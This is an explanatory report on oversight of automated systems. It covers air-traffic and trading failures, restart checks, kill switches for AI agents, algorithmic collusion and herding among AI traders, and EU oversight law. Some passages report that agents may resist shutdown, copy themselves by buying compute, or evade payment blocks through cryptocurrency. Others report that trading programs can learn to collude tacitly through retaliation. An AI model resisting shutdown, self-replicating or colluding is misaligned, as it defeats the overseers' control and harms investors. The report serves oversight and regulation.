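Staff at the Swanwick control centre began entering flight plans by hand. They had seven terminals, intended for correcting the few plans that the software normally rejected, and could process about 60 plans an hour. The automated system processes 700 to 800 an hour at a typical busy time. If 800 plans arrive each hour and staff enter 60, the backlog grows by 740 an hour and reaches 2,960 after four hours.

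The controllers' system stored four hours of flight data, which gave NATS some time. But flights change speed, route and altitude, so the data gradually became inaccurate. Staff concentrated on updating flights already in the air, and NATS limited how many others could take off. The limit for UK airspace was 360 flights an hour from 11:00, and NATS later cut it to 60 and then 30.

The panel found no reports of safety incidents directly caused by the failure. The fallback therefore kept people safe, but it could not maintain the service. The failure disrupted travel for more than 700,000 passengers, including about 300,000 whose flights were cancelled and 95,000 whose flights were more than three hours late. Some did not complete their journeys until the following weekend.

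NATS estimated that it would need about 200 more staff, at £10.75 million a year, to match 80% of the automated system's capacity by hand during the busiest seven months. It also expected that this much manual entry would cause more errors. The panel accepted that such a large expansion was not justified on safety or cost grounds, but told NATS to look for smaller improvements.

By a rough calculation, the decision is fairly close on cost alone. The panel put the total cost of the failure at £75 million to £100 million. If extra staff could prevent all of that cost, they would pay for themselves as long as such a failure happened at least once every seven to nine years. They would not prevent all of it, because running at 80% capacity on a busy day still means cancellations. Getting the automated system working sooner looks like a better use of the money.

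### Four hours before calling the manufacturer

Slow escalation prolonged the failure. NATS has four levels of engineering support. Level 1 engineers are always on site and cover 50 to 60 systems each. Level 2 engineers know roughly five systems well, Level 3 engineers are design experts, and Level 4 is the manufacturer.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:32 am | Both systems stop |
| 8:59 am | A Level 1 engineer tries to restart the software |
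| 9:06 am | NATS contacts the Level 2 engineer, who is on call at home |
| 10:43 am | NATS tells Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, that it will need to restrict flights |
| 11:47 am | The Level 2 engineer arrives on site |
| 11:53 am | NATS contacts a Level 3 engineer |
| 12:32 pm | The stored flight data runs out |
| 12:39 pm | The manufacturer joins a call |
| 12:58 pm | The manufacturer explains how to isolate the faulty message |
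| 2:27 pm | Automatic processing resumes |
| 6:03 pm | NATS lifts the last flight restrictions |

It was a public holiday, so the Level 2 engineer was on call instead of at the control centre. A full restart required someone on site, and the engineer took about an hour and a half to get there. The engineering team followed the escalation procedure one level at a time, and no single person was in charge of the incident.

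The manufacturer identified a solution 19 minutes into the call, and automatic processing resumed 89 minutes after that. If NATS had called the manufacturer at 9:06, when it first contacted the Level 2 engineer, then at the same pace automatic processing would have resumed at 10:54, just before flight restrictions began. That estimate is somewhat optimistic, because NATS's engineers had already done work that helped the manufacturer rule out several causes. But an earlier call would almost certainly have reduced the disruption.

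Instead of escalating one level at a time, operators could set a deadline. For example, NATS could call the manufacturer automatically if its own engineers had not restored the system within 30 minutes. Some calls would be unnecessary, but they would be much less disruptive than a day of cancelled flights.

NATS was also slow to warn airlines and airports. They could not question it directly until a conference call more than three hours after the failure, and one airport operator learned of the problem from BBC News. NATS worried that early warnings about faults it might soon fix would cause needless disruption, but airlines and airports strongly preferred to be told, because even an uncertain warning would have given them time to prepare.

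### How quickly manual skill fades

A fallback also needs people who know how to use it. NATS had more terminals at its Prestwick centre, but it had not trained the staff there to enter complete flight plans. Even trained staff can lose the skill, as Bainbridge warned in 1983.

In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998), Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined results from 53 articles. After more than a year without practice, performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who was average at the end of training would then score below about 92% of newly trained people. Performance fell more on mental tasks than on physical ones.

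Stephen Casner and colleagues found a similar difference when they tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position, working out the next step and recognising instrument failures. This is worrying for control rooms, where operating the controls is usually the easy part. An operator may remember how to disconnect a power line but take longer to work out which one needs disconnecting.

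Operators may need to practise running a system by hand more than once a year. *Optimal Training Frequency for Acquisition and Retention of High-Quality CPR Skills* (2019), a randomised trial, found that people who practised CPR every month were much more likely to perform it excellently after a year than those who practised every three, six or twelve months. However, CPR is a short, largely physical procedure, so the trial can't show how often a grid operator should practise.

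Engineers can also lose the skill to repair a system. NATS calculated that it would need 102 more engineers to have Level 2 staff on site at all times, but doubted it could keep them skilled, because they would mainly be waiting for faults. Its existing Level 2 engineers stay expert by working on projects. The panel suggested extra cover in busy periods instead. It also understood that the people who know the present flight-planning system well will have retired by 2030.

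Drills can reveal problems unrelated to individual skill. NATS's telephone conference system could not cope with the number of airlines and airports that needed it, and the panel thought realistic testing should have exposed this. It recommended regular industry-wide rehearsals because staff and systems change. A review of an air traffic failure in December 2014 had already criticised the lack of joint planning for major incidents.

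### Before switching it back on

Restarting is risky because the conditions that caused the failure may still be present. NATS's engineers restarted the flight-planning software several times, but each attempt failed because the flight plan that had caused the failure was still queued in another system. That system would delete the plan only after the flight-planning software confirmed receipt. Whenever the two reconnected, it resent the plan, and the flight-planning software shut itself down before it could confirm receipt.

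NATS had stopped new plans from entering the queue, but that left the old plan at the front. The manufacturer's engineers understood how the two systems worked together and told NATS to move that plan into a separate queue. Operators restarting a system therefore have to consider both the system itself and everything it will receive in its first few seconds.

Even a drill can cause losses if staff don't remove the test data afterwards. In October 2011, ten months before its router failed, Knight held a weekend disaster-recovery drill. One trading desk mistakenly kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and its software automatically offered prices based on that data, losing Knight nearly $7.5 million. Knight then added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist, but the SEC criticised it for fixing that error without asking what else could send bad orders.

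These failures and the blackout of 2003 suggest several checks to make before a restart.

| Check | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Has someone removed or isolated whatever triggered the failure? | NATS's queue sent the same flight plan after every restart |
| Does every copy of the software have the intended version? | Knight missed one server in eight |
| Is the data real and current? | Knight traded on test data |
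| Does the system's record match the outside world? | In 2003, a grid model showed a failed line as still in service |
| Are functions that staff switched off during the repair back on? | An analyst forgot to restart the grid model's five-minute timer |
| Have the people who use the system confirmed that it works? | FirstEnergy's computer staff restarted a server without asking operators about their alarms |

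A trading firm also has to compare its own record of orders and positions with the exchange's. If the program restarts with 400 orders recorded as failed when 150 of them had gone through, it may send those 150 again.

Engineers can then restart in stages. NATS first processed some test flight plans successfully at 1:26 pm, then waited another hour before resuming automatic processing. It began easing flight restrictions at 3:24 pm and took more than two and a half hours to remove them all. Restarting slowly delays more passengers, but it leaves staff with fewer flights to handle if the system fails again.

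Machine learning makes some of these checks harder. A program that has continued learning since its last approved version may behave differently even if nobody changed its code. Engineers can restore a saved version and check that it still gives the expected outputs for recorded cases. But traffic or prices may have changed since they saved it, so they also need to run it alongside the fallback for a while and compare the decisions of the two before letting it act.

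Apollo Go also restarted in stages, returning first to outlying parts of Wuhan, where simpler roads reduced the possible harm. But the company had not disclosed the repair or the cause of the failure, so passengers could not judge whether the same problem could stop the cars again.

### Can anyone switch off an AI agent?

The systems at Knight and NATS each belonged to one organisation, which could disconnect them. An AI agent may run on several cloud services in different countries and act through other companies' software. Peter Denton, who works in the Bank of England's payments operations, writes on the Bank's staff blog that such agents often have no single physical off switch and may resist being shut down.

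Denton, in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, proposes controlling AI agents' access to money. An agent could use money to hire people, advertise or buy computing power to copy itself. Most payments pass through a fairly small number of banks, card networks and payment companies, which already monitor and block transactions to enforce sanctions and rules against money laundering. He argues that withdrawing an agent's access to them could work as a kill switch.

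He also suggests registering the digital wallets that agents control, limiting how much agents can spend and on what, and flagging unusual payments. He would apply these rules only to agents, so people would keep their own financial freedom. Regulators could relax the rules if the danger turned out to be smaller than expected.

One advantage of the proposal is that a payment company can block a transaction without the agent's cooperation and without understanding its reasoning. Blocking payments is also easier to reverse than deleting a model. Denton cites a journalist whose shopping agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking for confirmation. A spending limit or a required approval could have prevented that purchase while still letting the agent search for eggs.

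But cutting off an agent's money only cuts its access, and the agent keeps running. Denton claims that AI systems without financial access can't act at a meaningful scale, which seems too strong. The five agents that control traffic signals in Beijing's Chaoyang district could cause heavy congestion without spending anything, and an agent that already has access to a company's computers could delete its files. An agent may also be able to get around the block with cryptocurrency, although Denton replies that it would usually have to exchange the cryptocurrency for ordinary money at some point, and that regulators could monitor those exchanges.

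A sudden block could also leave work half done. Suppose an agent is arranging emergency repairs to a power line and has paid for a crane but not for the crew. If its payments were stopped, someone would have to find out what it had agreed to and finish the job. Denton leaves open who should have the power to order a block. He suggests central banks could handle risks to financial stability and consumer regulators could oversee registration, or a new authority could do both.

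Any plan that depends on finding every copy of an agent faces a serious objection, because no single switch stops them all. Suppose copies run on eight cloud services, and each service has a 90% chance of stopping its copy promptly. If those chances are independent, the probability of stopping all eight promptly is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Knight's staff had the opposite problem with their eight servers, but there too, one server in the wrong state was enough to keep the bad orders coming.

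The objection is weaker for agents that control physical equipment or trade on an exchange, because their instructions must reach the equipment or the exchange to take effect. A city can disconnect its traffic signal controllers from the software and run them on a fixed plan. An exchange can reject a firm's orders at its gateway. Both can do this without locating the agent's computers or waiting for a foreign company to respond.

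Authorities with the power to shut down a model would still need a fallback for when they use it. If many cities and companies relied on the same model, shutting it down could stop all their services at once, much as the failure in Wuhan stopped a large number of cars. The authorities would need to know beforehand which services could stop safely, and which could continue by hand and for how long.

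## Overseeing systems that react to one another

Limiting a system or switching it off helps only if that system is at fault. Systems that react to one another can cause harm together even when each one does what its owner intended.

### Five firms with the same selling rule

Imagine that five trading firms own shares in the same company, and each will sell its whole holding if the price falls 5% below what it paid. They bought at different prices, so they will sell at different prices. Each firm's sale lowers the price by $2. The shares are trading at $97 when mildly bad news takes them to $95.

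| Firm | Paid | Sells at or below | Price before its sale | Price after its sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $95.00 | $95 | $93 |
| B | $98 | $93.10 | $93 | $91 |
| C | $96 | $91.20 | $91 | $89 |
| D | $94 | $89.30 | $89 | $87 |
| E | $92 | $87.40 | $87 | $85 |

The news lowered the price by $2, and the selling lowered it by another $10. Yet each of the five risk managers could truthfully report that the rule had worked, the firm had stayed within its limits and the kill switch had been ready.

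Firm C's manager could have ended the fall at $91 by keeping her shares. But she couldn't see the other firms' holdings or rules, and if they had sold anyway, her firm would have taken a larger loss without stopping the fall.

The five firms' selling prices are $1.90 apart, so if each sale had lowered the price by just $1.80, only Firm A would have sold. Whether the rule is dangerous therefore depends on how many buyers there are that day and what the other firms hold, and no single firm knows both.

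These firms use a written rule, much like the stop orders in the Flash Crash. AI agents could also act alike without anyone choosing a common rule. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading agents built on large language models, warns that agents with similar training data and reasoning may produce similar trading signals, and that many may then sell at once.

### How two programs learn to trade less

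Systems that react to one another can also do harm without causing a crash. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji tested whether trading programs that don't communicate could learn to collude, meaning to keep their joint profits above the competitive level.

In the simulated market, two programs learn the true value of an asset before anyone else and decide how much to trade. Other traders place random orders. A third group of investors responds to the price but not to news. A market maker, a dealer who takes the other side of trades, sees only the combined orders of the programs and the random traders, and sets one price for everyone. The true value then becomes public, the programs take their profit or loss, and the next period begins with a new asset.

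Suppose the asset is worth $12 more than usual, and the price rises by $1 for every 1,000 shares the programs buy. If we ignore the random orders, the programs' profits would be as follows.

| Orders | Program A earns | Program B earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both buy 4,000 shares | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Both buy 3,000 shares | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| A buys 4,000 and B buys 3,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 |

The competitive outcome is for each program to buy 4,000, because neither can then do better by changing only its own order. As a cartel, they would buy 3,000 each and both earn more, but either could gain by secretly buying extra. The cartel also hurts whoever sells to the programs, because the price rises by $6 instead of $8.

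The programs used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. Each kept a table of estimated values for 15 possible order sizes in every possible combination of the asset's value, the previous asset's value and the previous price. After each period, the program adjusted one estimate slightly towards the latest result. It chose order sizes mostly at random at first, then increasingly picked the size with the highest estimate. It had no information about its rival and could not send messages.

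Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions of each experiment and continued each session until neither program's strategy had changed for a million periods, which took between about 20 million and 50 billion periods. With little random trading and many investors who ignored news, the programs ended up about three-quarters of the way from competition to a perfect cartel, and their profits were about 10% above the competitive level. The gain was modest because even a perfect cartel would earn only slightly more than competing programs. In the table, profits are $16,000 under competition and $18,000 under a perfect cartel, so three-quarters of the way is $17,500, or about 9% more than under competition.

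### Retaliation and excess caution

The programs limited their trading based on the previous price. When there were few random orders, an unusually large price move towards the asset's value meant that someone had traded heavily. The programs learned to place small orders after a modest price move and large ones after a big move.

To test this, the researchers forced one program to trade more for a single period. It earned more and its rival lost money. In the next period both traded heavily, which hurt both, and they then gradually returned to small orders. Economists call this pattern a punishment, although the programs had only learned which orders earned the most after which prices. Collusion fell to zero when the researchers removed the previous price from the programs' inputs, which is strong evidence that retaliation had sustained it.

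When there was a lot of random trading, the programs still colluded but did not retaliate. A large order sometimes lost heavily because random traders happened to buy at the same moment. The program then underestimated the value of large orders and rarely tried them again, so the error persisted. The effect of a lucky gain did not last, because the program repeated the order and soon corrected its estimate. Both programs therefore placed orders that were too small, and each benefited because the other did the same. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

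In both cases, prices reflected the assets' true values less accurately. The programs earned about 54 units each per period. With little random trading, almost all of their combined profit came from the investors who ignored news, who lost about 108 units. With heavy random trading, those investors lost about 88 and the random traders about 20. The collusion generally weakened as the researchers increased the number of programs from two to nine.

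A risk manager at either firm would have little to object to. Her program makes money and places modest orders. It trades too little to approach its position limit, which is meant to catch excessive trading. If she made it trade more, retaliation could cost her firm money. To spot the collusion, she would need to know how the programs would trade if they competed, which her firm's records don't show.

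### Would it happen in a real market?

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and the researchers themselves say there was none. They define collusion by behaviour, as programs earning more than they would under competition when each could gain for one period at the other's expense. Whether there was an agreement may matter a great deal in court, but the investors on the other side lose the same amount either way.

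Brown's objection is stronger against the overcautious programs. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes a distinction between "genuine" collusion, sustained by rewards and punishments, and "spurious" collusion, in which the algorithms have failed to find a more profitable move. Spurious collusion should be easier to break. The overcautious programs did not retaliate, so a firm with a better program could trade more and keep the gain.

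The length of the training is another problem. Hao Yang (2025), who discussed *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* at a workshop, asked whether firms train for so long and whether market conditions stay the same during training. At 1,000 simulated periods a second, 20 million periods would take about five and a half hours, but 50 billion would take about 19 months. Dou and colleagues answer that hedge funds often train their programs in simulated markets, where long training is more practical. But a program that learns to collude in a simulator may not collude outside it. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, cites research in which collusion broke down when programs moved from their training environment to the market. The review also finds little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices.

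Newer methods weaken some of these objections. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) notes that a million periods would last decades for a seller who changes prices hourly, but shows that more advanced algorithms sometimes learn to collude much faster. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) describes several deep-learning methods that also reached prices above the competitive level.

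Real competitors also differ from one another. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) calls most studies' use of identical settings for every algorithm "highly unrealistic", though its own results suggest that differences can sometimes increase collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) paired a Q-learning program with an agent built on a language model in a pricing game. The two never settled into collusion in ten runs with the Q-learner's strategy frozen, or in ten more in which it kept learning. Each run lasted only 1,000 rounds, so the study could have missed collusion that takes longer to develop. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) argues that collusion depends on the algorithms changing their prices at the same moment, which they don't do in most markets.

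Most of this research concerns shops and other sellers, so it applies only loosely to securities trading. Dou and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. They have shown that independent programs can learn to collude, and roughly when, but nobody yet knows how often this happens in live trading. They also warn against the obvious remedy of limiting what a program can remember. This would make retaliation harder, but it could also make the programs more cautious and so produce collusion by the other route.

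### Do agents built on language models herd?

Herding means that many traders buy or sell the same asset at the same time. They may be copying one another or reacting to the same information in the same way.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied the second possibility. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied the price, its recent movements and analysts' opinions. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between the asset's price and its true value, and measured how similar the remaining parts were. More capable models behaved more alike, and two models from the same company were not significantly more alike than two from different companies. If that holds more widely, a firm can't rely on using a different supplier to make its agent behave differently from other firms' agents. But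 seven models give only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the link between capability and similarity is less certain than the paper's statistics imply.

The similarity matters because independent mistakes tend to cancel out and shared ones do not. If σ² is the variance of one trader's remaining behaviour and ρ is the average correlation between traders, the variance of the average across *N* traders is

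(1 − ρ)σ² / *N* + ρσ².

The variance from independent errors shrinks as more traders join, but the variance from shared errors stays the same. Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for one model and a floor of 0.010. With 100 independent traders, the variance would fall to about 0.0002, but with 100 traders as similar as these models, it would fall only to about 0.0101. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) similarly notes that market rules that cope well with random errors may not cope with correlated ones.

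Ross and colleagues then put agents into a simulated market with one asset, whose true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. Each run used copies of one model alongside traders who placed random orders. As agents replaced the random traders, the price followed the true value more closely. When every trader was an agent, the average error was between about $1.33 and $2.10, depending on the model.

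In another version, every agent received eight comments each round. According to all of them, the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high, and the agents should trade on a lower figure. With only agents in the market, the pricing error was now five to seven times as large as with only random traders. The share of the agents' orders that pushed the price towards the asset's true value fell from 100% under neutral comments to between 42% and 68% under the misleading ones.

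This test included the shared error by design, so it can't show how often real agents would all believe the same false story. A real market would also contain people and firms with other sources of information. But the test does show how completely the benefit can reverse, which a firm would have missed if it had tested its agent only with accurate information.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on trading agents built on language models. In experiments at the Federal Reserve, such agents herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information. In other research, models largely copied whatever analyst's rating appeared in a report, even when the rating was fake. These findings are compatible, because an agent can ignore what other traders do and still act like them if it has read the same report.

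How the agents learn also makes a difference. The European Central Bank's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a simulation in which AI investors decided whether to take their money out of a fund that could fail if too many of them left. Every failure lowered the value that Q-learning investors placed on staying, so they learned to leave too readily. Investors built on language models were less prone to runs but harder to predict. A bias similar to the Q-learners' appeared in Dou and colleagues' experiments, where a bad experience also had too lasting an effect. The excess caution raised the programs' profits in those experiments, but in the ECB's simulation it could make the fund fail.

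### Project Logos

Central banks have begun their own tests. On 4 June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, launched Project Logos with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. According to the BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the project will put portfolio managers built on language models into a simulated market and compare them with managers that follow written rules. The researchers will study how the agents interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints over time.

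According to a BIS poster, the researchers also want to find out what makes the agents act alike, whether stress strengthens that tendency, and which interventions help. The comparison with written rules is valuable because without it, a simulated crash could simply reflect how the researchers built the market. The BIS plans to publish a working prototype and a report, but announced no results at the launch.

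Results from even a good simulation may not hold in real markets. Ross and colleagues simulated a market with a single asset whose true value did not depend on what traders did. In real markets, a fall in one asset can force investors to sell others, buyers can withdraw, and firms change their strategies after a loss. Some of these differences would make herding worse and others would dampen it. Ren and colleagues found no study that had measured herding among agents in live trading. Simulations are therefore much more useful for identifying possible failures and comparing remedies than for estimating how likely those failures are.

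### Breeden's speech and the industry's answer

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra on 30 June 2026 that existing rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind (*Agents of change*, Breeden, 2026). She said that having a person approve every action an agent takes is "unlikely to be realistic". She wanted regulators to ask whether they can observe and contain the combined behaviour of firms' models, as well as whether each firm uses its models well.

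She suggested that designers might build public policy objectives into the goals they give agents. She also suggested that markets might need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She presented these safeguards as questions to explore through simulations and did not propose a rule.

Breeden accepted that the danger had not yet arrived, citing the FMSB review's evidence that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but she warned that this could change quickly. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee had said on 1 April that firms were not yet using AI agents in ways that threatened the whole system (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*).

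The industry responds that existing controls, such as order checks and kill switches, are enough, and FMSB sees no clear need for separate rules on AI models. Yang's comments lend this view some support from outside the industry. He argued that the learning programs behaved much as economic theory predicts, so past policies based on that theory remain largely valid.

Those controls are well suited to a fault inside one firm, but in the five-firm example all of them could work and the price would still reach $85. Human approval would not have helped either, because each manager had a good reason to approve her own firm's sale. Breeden is right that someone has to look beyond the individual firm.

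It is less clear that markets need a new kind of stop. Existing circuit breakers could interrupt the five firms' sales. A stop aimed only at AI agents would require the exchange to know which orders came from them. It could also remove buyers when the market most needs them, because in Ross and colleagues' simulation the agents brought the price back towards its true value whenever their information was accurate. Neither kind of stop would do much about collusion, which can continue for years without a sudden price move.

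On 13 April 2026 the Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM) warned that systems of several AI agents could steer prices on their own, and that shared data and social media manipulation could make markets more vulnerable. It told firms to keep human oversight visible and responsibility clear, partly to prevent collusion that nobody had coordinated, according to RegAlert's *Human Involvement and Clear Responsibility Crucial for AI Deployment in Capital Markets* (2026). Clear responsibility would help a regulator find someone to question, but a person inside one firm would struggle to notice that its program and a rival's have both learned to hold back from competing. The AFM's plan to work with other regulators in the Netherlands and abroad may help more with this problem.

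### Robotaxis that block one another

Robotaxis can block one another even when one company runs them all. After the San Francisco power cut, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noticed in photographs that some robotaxis were blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith pointed out that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the company treats each car as independent.

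Suppose three robotaxis stand one behind another in a narrow street, and each needs a remote worker's confirmation before it moves. Each answer takes 30 seconds to give and expires if the car can't use it. The rear car asks first, then the middle one, then the front one. If staff answer in that order, the first two answers are wasted because neither car can move. The front car leaves after the third answer, and the other two have to ask again, which brings the total to five answers in 150 seconds. If staff had started with the front car and worked back, they would have needed only three answers in 90 seconds.

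A worker who sees one car at a time can answer every question correctly and still keep the street blocked. Adding workers would shorten the wait but wouldn't put the requests in the right order. Smith suspected that poor handling of requests can make delays grow far longer than a staff shortage would explain. He was speculating about Waymo and had not seen its system for ordering requests.

One company can fix this more easily than competing traders can, because it knows where all its cars are and can tell one of them to move first. When several companies operate in a city, nobody knows where all the cars are or can direct them all. California can now order fleets out of an emergency area, but it directs each fleet as a whole. If three companies all send their cars out by the quickest street, they may choose the same one. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans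 that allow for lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and cars blocking the road, and that involve local officials as well as companies.

### Who could see the whole

Each sector has someone who could watch the combined result, but they lack some of the data they would need.

| Sector | Who could watch the whole | What they can see | What they lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial markets | Regulators and, for their own market, exchanges | Orders and trades, and which firm placed them | Which AI model lay behind an order, and what information it had used |
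| Robotaxis | City traffic centres and state regulators | Congestion, and reports from police and fire crews | Where every company's cars have stopped, and how many are waiting for help |
| Power grids | The grid operator | Voltages and power flows | In Spain in 2025, how far power stations were falling short on voltage control |

Financial regulators could start by measuring herding with the records they have. Ren and colleagues point to a standard method, the Lakonishok–Shleifer–Vishny measure, which compares the proportion of traders buying a particular share with the usual proportion across the market, then subtracts the difference that chance would produce. If 70 of 100 agents buy a share when half usually would, the difference is 20 percentage points. Subtracting the roughly 4 points expected by chance leaves about 16. The calculation requires records from many firms, and someone has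 to identify which traders are AI agents.

A high score would not show whether anything was wrong. The 70 agents may have bought because a company reported excellent results, or because they all read the same false headline. To tell the difference, a regulator would need to know what information each agent had used. Ren and colleagues found that no study of trading agents recorded everything needed to reconstruct even one decision, and none recorded coordination between firms in a live market.

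Asking agents to explain their reasoning would not be enough to detect collusion. In one experiment that Ren and colleagues describe, the model whose stated reasoning best matched its behaviour still kept prices above the competitive level. Suppliers can also update a model without telling the firms that use it, so one update could change the behaviour of many firms' agents on the same day. A regulator with only trading records would see the change without knowing what caused it.

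On the roads, officials would need both better data and the authority to act on it. Smith describes local officials as often among the best informed and least empowered people in the field. San Francisco's dispatchers, for example, were left waiting on hold during the power cut.

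## What laws and regulators require

A law can try to keep an opaque system under control by requiring a capable person to oversee it, or by requiring specific safeguards and making someone responsible for them. The European Union's AI Act relies on capable overseers for high-risk systems, including some used in traffic control and utilities. EU and US trading rules rely mainly on specific safeguards.

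### What an overseer must be able to do

Most of the AI Act's duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. It divides them between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Under Article 14, the provider has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

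- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A city that buys a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the supplier and the authorities and suspend use without undue delay.

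The two articles cover much of what Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight. The override and the stop button give the overseer causal power, and the duties on understanding and interpretation provide epistemic access. In City B, where Ana's program replaced her signal plan after 30 seconds, the supplier would probably have breached Article 14. The city left her alone for ten hours with almost nothing to do, which would be hard to reconcile with "necessary support". But neither article directly addresses the bonus that rewarded her for ignoring pedestrians.

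The duty to promote awareness of automation bias looks weak, because being aware of a bias doesn't remove it. In Pakistan, incorrect AI advice misled even doctors whose training had covered how to evaluate AI output.

Article 14 also sets no general limit on how many machines one person may oversee or how quickly that person must be able to respond. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, it requires at least two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border control.

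### Which traffic and utility systems are high-risk

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in road traffic, in critical digital infrastructure such as data centres, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives draft examples of what counts.

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | AI that analyses traffic flow but doesn't directly change anything |
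| Water | AI pressure sensors; AI that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water | – |
| Gas | – | AI that predicts when a pipeline needs maintenance |
| Electricity | AI that detects anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdowns | AI that forecasts demand, or warns operators of a likely outage |

A system like Chaoyang's five agents would be high-risk in Europe because it changes the signals itself. Google's Green Light is harder to classify. It resembles the analysis tool in the table, since an engineer has to make every change. But according to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission's draft guidelines also say that human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk class, because only the system's intended purpose matters.

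The electricity examples are harder to reconcile. In one, AI that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, but in another, anomaly detection is not high-risk when a human operator checks the result. A single control-room program could easily fit both descriptions.

The Commission would exclude outage warning systems because a false warning would not itself cause an outage. The Commission does not account for missed warnings, such as those that never reached FirstEnergy's operators in 2003. It also argues that a warning system is only one of several safety measures, which is a fair reason only if the other measures still work when the warning system fails.

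Robotaxis mostly fall outside Articles 14 and 26, because the Act leaves vehicles to the EU's separate vehicle-approval laws. Trading systems are outside them too. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2026) says in a briefing on algorithmic trading that AI-based trading is not currently a high-risk use, though the list of high-risk uses is open to review every year. The law firm CMS warns in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* that adding trading to the list could make European markets less competitive.

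### When the duties apply

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will now apply to infrastructure and the other listed uses from 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. For AI built into products that have their own EU safety laws, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

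According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, infrastructure AI in use before 2 December 2027 is exempt from Article 14 unless its design changes significantly, but public authorities must make their systems comply by 2 August 2030. A private water company could therefore install a system in November 2027 and run it for years without meeting Article 14, while a city that installed AI traffic signals that same month would have until 2030 to comply.

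Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows a "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that they had by then published only one, on quality management. The standard that will cover human oversight was still unfinished, so providers have the list in Article 14 but no agreed way to show that they meet it.

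### Exact duties for trading firms

Trading firms have had much more specific duties since 2018. The main rules are in Regulation 2017/589, known as RTS 6, a binding supplement to the EU's law on investment services. ESMA's non-binding briefing of 26 February 2026 explains how supervisors should apply the rules.

RTS 6 covers any trading in which a computer sets some part of an order, such as its price, size or timing. A firm is still covered if a trader must approve each order, because the computer has set the terms. The same rules apply whether the computer uses a written formula or a neural network.

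| Duty | What the firm must do |
|---|---|
| Testing | Test algorithms before use and after every material change |
| Stress testing | Show that its systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades in the previous six months |
| Limits on orders | Apply price collars, maximum order values and volumes, message limits and a throttle on repeated automatic trades |
| Real-time monitoring | Have both the trader in charge and an independent risk function watch for disorderly trading, with alerts within five seconds of an event |
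| Emergency stop | Be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, at any or all trading venues |
| Annual review | Assess its compliance with each relevant article and get senior management's approval |

Deciding what counts as a material change is harder when a program learns. ESMA says firms should consider retesting after certain changes, including retraining a machine-learning component. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a large change that nobody has tested. For example, if a program adjusted itself every night and each adjustment raised its average order size by 1%, its orders would be about twice as large after 70 nights.

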